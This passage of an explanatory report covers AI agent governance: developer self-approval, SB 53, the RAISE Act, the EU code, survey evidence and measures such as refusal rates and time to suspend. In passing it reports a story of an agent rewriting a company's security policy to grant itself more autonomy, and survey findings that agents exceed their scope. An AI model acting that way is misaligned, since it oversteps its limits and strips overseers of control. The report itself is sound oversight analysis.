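Anthropic's trust can also request an outside review of the substance of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic added both powers in April (Anthropic, 2026). Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their comments will usually arrive after the chief executive has decided. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

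A developer could adopt the banks' three lines of defense without much redesign. Research and product teams would be responsible for the risks of the models they build. A safety team could block a launch, and its head could appeal to a board committee. Internal auditors would look for agents that staff had started using without a review, and check that unfavorable test results had reached decision-makers. Auditors who understand frontier models would be hard to find, so the company might have to hire outside specialists to work with its internal auditors.

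### What the law asks for

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe their internal governance and how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also explain how they review those risks before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. Developers send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months, but don't need its approval.

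New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered, so publicity may deter developers more than the fine does.

The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it helps a developer show that it complies with the AI Act. The code goes furthest on internal structure, where it comes close to the three lines model of risk management. It asks signatories to have a board committee or similar body oversee risk, managers own the risks, and an executive who doesn't also run research or product development, such as a chief risk officer, monitor them. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, provides assurance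 that the risk management works. The code covers a model's development as well as its release, but how far the AI Act applies to a model that never leaves the company is less clear.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to SB 53 and the EU code. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes, but the document doesn't name a chief risk officer or an internal auditor. Its threshold for severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's, so a risk could fall below that framework's threshold and still count under the law.

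### Should developers approve their own agents?

Developers argue that they know their models best and that the field moves too fast for slow approvals. Anthropic notes that no well-established organizations or procedures exist for outside review of its risk reports. If a company released a new model every six weeks and waited 30 days for reviewers each time, it would spend over two-thirds of that time waiting. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

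Critics object that the people who decide whether to deploy an agent benefit from approving it. A launch brings in revenue, and an internal agent can speed up the company's research, while much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. Competition also gives a developer a reason to deploy whatever its tests find. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The promise therefore applies when a delay would hurt the company least, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

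OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It has to announce the change, show that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. A bank can't similarly use a competitor's conduct to justify weaker safeguards on its disputes agent, because its customers have the same right to a refund even if another bank refuses one.

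Insiders' expertise is a strong reason for them to run the tests and write the recommendation. It is a weaker reason for the chief executive to make the final decision, since a board committee or an outside reviewer can read the same evidence. Speed matters too, but a developer could set deadlines for its reviewers and send late cases to the board, as a bank can send them to a reviewer's superior. Anthropic itself expects that the best arrangement would have third parties judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Until such bodies exist, the case for giving someone independent the power to block deployment is strongest for internal use, where no customer can refuse the product and few outsiders know that it is running.

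## How well these structures work in practice

Many companies have an approval process for AI agents, but there is much less evidence that staff follow it, and very little that it prevents harm. Most of the figures come from surveys, and many of the sponsors sell governance software, audits or advice. Regulators and universities have produced a few studies, and research on how companies approve software changes fills some of the gaps.

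### Whether the structures exist

In Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), 21% of respondents say their company has a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 directors and executives in 24 countries in August and September 2025. The report doesn't give the wording of the question behind this figure, so respondents may have understood "mature" differently. In a later article, Deloitte wrote that about 80% of companies lack mature capabilities such as clear boundaries for agents, real-time monitoring and audit trails. The survey report has no figures for these individual controls, and a company that had all of them but didn't consider its governance mature would count among the 80%.

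The low figure may also reflect how few agents companies had at the time. Only 23% used them even moderately, and a company with one agent in a test environment has little reason to build a mature governance model. More worryingly, one AI leader Deloitte interviewed had discovered that their company had no clear inventory of its active AI tools and models, because teams had built them without central tracking.

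For *Scaling AI in IT Operations* (2026), Ivanti, which sells IT management software, surveyed 1,500 IT professionals at organizations with at least 500 employees in February and March 2026. While 85% said every AI agent and workflow in their IT organization had a named, accountable owner, only 42% said accountability was clear. If the same people answered both questions, at least 43% reported that every agent had an owner but did not say accountability was clear. Some may have taken the second question to be about AI in general. Accountability for an agent could also be unclear even when it has a named owner. A clerk might know that the head of card disputes owns the disputes agent, but not whether the head or the security chief is accountable for a fraudulent refund.

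Official figures from Britain show a similar pattern. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) of firms they regulate. Neither regulator sells governance software. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024), 84% of firms had someone accountable for their AI framework, but most reported three or more accountable people or bodies. The survey is old for this subject, though the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* says the regulators are working on an update. Also, a person accountable for a framework may not be accountable for each agent.

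The largest academic survey is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), with responses from 628 organizations, including 352 financial firms and 130 regulators. Among the financial firms, 52% were adopting agentic AI, though more than half of those were only running pilots. Regulators and firms disagreed about who should be accountable when AI causes harm. The regulators' most common answer (38%) was that the financial institution is primarily responsible, but only 18% of the firms agreed. The firms' most common answer (35%) was to decide case by case, so a firm that waits until something goes wrong may find that its regulator already holds it responsible.

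### Whether people follow them

At companies with AI policies, 24% of employees told Ivanti that people follow those policies "very consistently", meaning almost all the time. The other 76% may include employees who think people usually follow them, but a rule that people usually follow is a weak control on an agent that can pay customers.

Surveys about human approval give very different but compatible results. In KPMG's *As AI Agents Scale Across the Enterprise, Who Is Accountable* (2026), 63% of organizations require people to validate agents' outputs, up from 22% a year earlier. In a survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, only 24% said they keep a human in the loop for most tasks, while 53% let agents do low-risk tasks alone and review riskier ones. A bank whose employees check only refunds above $200, for example, could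 count toward both KPMG's 63% and the Alliance's 53%. Neither survey measured how carefully people check, and studies of reviewers have found that their attention fades.

### More governance and more agents

The audit and certification firm Schellman (2026) surveyed 525 people involved in AI governance at US companies with at least 500 employees and $100 million in revenue. Among organizations that called their governance mature, 78% had agents in production, compared with 22% of those that called it "developing". State of AI's *Everything You've Been Told About AI Governance Slowing You Down Is Wrong* (2026) concludes that these figures do not support the belief that governance slows the deployment of agents.

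The comparison between companies doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it can't show how fast any one of them would have moved with less review. State of AI acknowledges that a company with a large budget and good engineers will probably do well at both governance and deployment. Companies may also have added governance because they had already deployed agents. A bank running 40 agents has to build an inventory and train reviewers, which a bank with none can put off.

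The comparison also leaves out companies in the middle. Overall, 46% of respondents have agents in production. Among the 27% that called their governance fully mature, the figure is 78%, which accounts for about 21 percentage points of the total. The other 25 points must come from the remaining 73% of companies, so about 34% of those have agents in production. The gap between 78% and 34% is still large. It is good evidence that thorough governance and widespread deployment can go together, but having more agents in production doesn't make a company safer.

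### Why the figures are weak

Nearly all these numbers are self-ratings. Schellman's headline is that 74% of enterprises say they are ready for an AI audit and "only 27% actually are", but nobody audited them. The 27% is the share that rated their own governance as fully mature. Confidence is a poor guide to events in surveys that compare the two. In AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), more than four in five organizations were confident that they could prevent unauthorized access to data, yet between 62% and 72% of those organizations reported unauthorized access involving AI.

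Sponsors influence a survey's questions and the presentation of its results. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, paid for the Cloud Security Alliance survey and helped write the questionnaire. Of the respondents, 82% had discovered at least one previously unknown agent in the past year. The press release described this as 82% of enterprises that "have unknown AI agents", but the figure would include a company that registered the agent the day it was found. The result is still useful, because 68% had said they could see their agents well. However, Token Security had little reason to ask how many of the unknown agents were harmless.

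The surveys also count different things as use of agents.

| Survey | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, August–September 2025 | Companies using agents at least moderately | 23% |
| KPMG, first quarter of 2026 | Organizations actively deploying agents | 54% |
| Ivanti, February–March 2026 | IT organizations using agents for at least several important workflows | 57% |
| Schellman, April–May 2026 | Organizations with agents in production | 46% |
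| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, published April 2026 | Financial firms adopting agentic AI, including pilots | 52% |

Adoption grew quickly during this period, which explains some of the spread. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what an agent was.

### What happened at FinCo

The most detailed account of a failed approval process is still that of FinCo, the financial firm whose staff went back to unapproved AI tools because its committees were slow. FinCo's board ordered a redesign, but the briefing by van der Meulen and colleagues reports no results from the redesign.

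The same briefing mentions organizations that cut the time for complex decisions in half, but that figure doesn't describe FinCo. Van der Meulen's *Realizing Decentralized Economies of Scale* took it from a 2022 survey of 342 organizational leaders about business decisions in general. The organizations that decided faster had replaced detailed policies with a few broad principles. Burnham's *Balance AI innovation and risk with ‘minimum viable governance’* also attributes the figure to this earlier research.

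The survey is weak evidence even for ordinary decisions. Its performance comparisons cover only 61 large organizations. Van der Meulen split these into centralized and decentralized groups, then split the decentralized group by how well developed the organizations' policy practices were. If both splits were roughly even, the last two groups had about fifteen organizations each. Good management may also explain both the shorter policies and the faster decisions.

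The FinCo case shows that a company can have principles, a policy, committees and a secure platform and still see unauthorized use of AI spread. But one firm isn't enough to establish how common the problem is, and the six-month approval is a single example that may have been much slower than average. The account also omits how many harmful proposals the committees stopped, so it covers only the drawbacks of the delay.

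### Four recurring failures

#### Approvals that nobody refuses

The best evidence of committees that approve almost everything comes from IT departments, where change advisory boards decide whether to approve major changes to systems. A regulator's review of British financial firms, quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, found that these boards approved over 90% of the changes they reviewed, and some had rejected none in 2019. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, based on a long-running research program on software teams, reports no evidence that formal outside review is associated with fewer failed changes. The program's 2019 report, quoted by Redgate, found that extra approvals led to larger and less frequent releases, which are likely to be riskier.

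These findings may not carry over to agents, because the research compares teams that differ in many ways and an agent's actions can be harder to reverse than a software change. If an agent deletes a dispute file, for example, nobody can recover the evidence in it. A high approval rate also doesn't necessarily mean that reviews are lax, since owners may fix or drop weak proposals before the meeting. No company appears to have published refusal rates for AI agents.

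A bank should be suspicious if its committee goes through a long run of proposals without refusing any. If one proposal in ten deserves refusal, a committee that judged every proposal correctly would have a 1.5% chance of refusing none out of 40 (0.9^40 ≈ 0.015). With ten proposals the chance would be 35%, so a small bank that reviews about ten a year can't learn much from one year's results.

#### Queues that push staff to unregistered agents

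FinCo is the documented case of a queue forming. A hypothetical committee that receives twelve proposals a month and decides eight would have 48 waiting after a year, and a new proposal would take six months to reach the front.

Ivanti also describes employees using unsanctioned tools to get around slow approvals. Its survey found that regulated industries, including government, healthcare and education, had the highest rates of unsanctioned use and the lowest rates of employer-provided tools. So a company may need to offer approved tools as well as faster decisions. If waiting times and discoveries of unregistered agents rise together, delays are probably leading staff to bypass the approval process. A fall in new proposals can also be a bad sign, because staff may have stopped seeking approval.

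#### Committees where nobody owns the result

No agent's failure appears to have been publicly traced to a committee in which nobody was responsible for the result, so the evidence is indirect. Besides the Ivanti and British figures, Schellman's survey, reported in *State of AI*, found that only 54% of organizations testing or using agents had assigned clear roles and accountability for the agents' decisions.

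A bank can check in an afternoon whether responsibility for an agent is clear. It separately asks the head of card disputes, the head of retail banking, the security chief and the chair of the risk committee who must act if the agent starts refusing valid claims. If they give different names, the approval record hasn't made responsibility clear. Meeting minutes can have the same fault. "The committee will monitor refusals" doesn't assign the work to a specific person, whereas naming a manager and a deadline lets the bank tell when the work is late and who is responsible.

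#### Permissions that grow after approval

The closest thing to a documented case of an agent expanding its own autonomy is a second-hand story. According to Okoone's *Organizations face a major AI governance gap*, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike told a 2026 conference that an agent at a Fortune 50 company had rewritten the company's security policy to give itself more autonomy. Every credential check had passed, and someone discovered the change by chance. The story is hard to check because the company is anonymous, and CrowdStrike sells protection against such events. The accidents at PocketOS and Amazon were different because they involved access that was too broad from the start.

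Surveys suggest the conditions for this failure are common. Only 21% of respondents to a Cloud Security Alliance survey had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and many agents kept their credentials after their work had ended. Zenity's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* describes another of the alliance's studies, in which over half of organizations had agents that exceeded their intended scope. An agent can exceed its scope with permissions it has had since launch, so this figure doesn't measure growth in permissions. The bank's nightly comparison of live settings with the approval record can detect that growth if it covers permissions as well as limits. Any permission without a matching approval is a warning, even if the agent has never used it.

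### What a company could measure

A bank can detect most of these failures with four measures, using records it largely has already.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Share of proposals refused, with separate figures for those withdrawn or changed | A year in which reviewers changed nothing |
| Time to decision by tier | Working days from a complete request to a decision, including cases still waiting | Low-tier agents wait as long as high-tier ones |
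| Inventory coverage | Share of agents found running that are in the inventory | Searches keep finding agents that can pay or delete |
| Time to suspend | Time from the start of a fault to the agent's last action | Nobody has measured it |

The refusal rate alone is a poor measure of how well review works. Suppose a committee receives 40 proposals, refuses 4, sees owners withdraw 6, approves 20 with new conditions and accepts 10 unchanged. It refused 10% of the proposals, but review changed the outcome for 75%. The bank shouldn't set a target for refusals, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting good agents. It can learn more by checking later which approved agents it had to suspend, and whether anyone had raised the fault during the review.

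Companies need to measure time to decision separately for each tier. If a bank decides 90 low-tier cases in 3 days each and 10 high-tier cases in 120 days each, the average is under 15 days, which is far from the actual time for either tier. Counting only finished cases is also misleading, since it would leave out a proposal that has been waiting for nine months. Van der Meulen and colleagues treat a lengthening time to decision, along with growing unauthorized use, as a sign that governance now hinders innovation more than it reduces risk.

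#### Counting agents nobody has found

Inventory coverage is harder to measure because the bank doesn't know how many agents it has. Many companies lack even a basic list of their agents. In a survey about agent security, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 21% of organizations had a real-time registry and another 32% had records that they didn't update in real time.

A bank can estimate how many agents it has by searching twice, a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose a search of active credentials finds 60 agents, a separate search of AI bills finds 50, and 40 appear in both. The credential search found 40 of the 50 agents on the bills, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all agents, the bank has about 75 (60 ÷ 0.8). The two searches found 70 agents between them, so they probably missed about five. If the bank's inventory lists 56 of the 75, it covers about 75% of them.

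The estimate assumes that the searches are independent. Both would miss an agent that runs under an employee's login on a free account, so the true number is probably higher. The bank should also report coverage separately for each risk tier.

#### Timing a suspension

ISACA, a professional association, polled more than 3,400 people in fields such as IT audit and security (*AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape*, 2026). Of these, 56% didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system in a security incident, and another 32% believed they could do it within an hour. Only 12% said their organization had a documented shutdown process that it tested regularly. If these percentages are all of the full sample, at least 20% of respondents believed they could halt a system within an hour but didn't report having such a process.

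The bank should measure the time it takes to notice a fault separately from the time it takes to stop the agent. A faulty disputes agent can pay out $7,000 an hour, so cutting the shutdown time from five minutes to one saves less than $500. Noticing the fault after two hours instead of six saves about $26,000, even with the $40,000 daily limit. A shutdown drill won't reveal slow detection unless staff plant a fault in the test environment without telling the people who monitor the agent.

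#### Measuring harm

All four measures describe the process, so the bank also has to measure harm to customers. A count of incidents can mislead, because a company that looks harder will find more. Box's *Control* makes this point about survey results in which organizations with more mature governance reported more incidents. The 20 disputes that employees re-examine each day are a better guide, because the bank picks them at random, whether or not anyone has complained.

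A bank could test a new approval process by introducing it in a randomly chosen half of its divisions six months before the others. It could then compare waiting times, unregistered agents and wrong decisions in the two groups. If the bank had only ten divisions, the comparison would reveal large differences in waiting times but would probably miss a change in rare, serious accidents.
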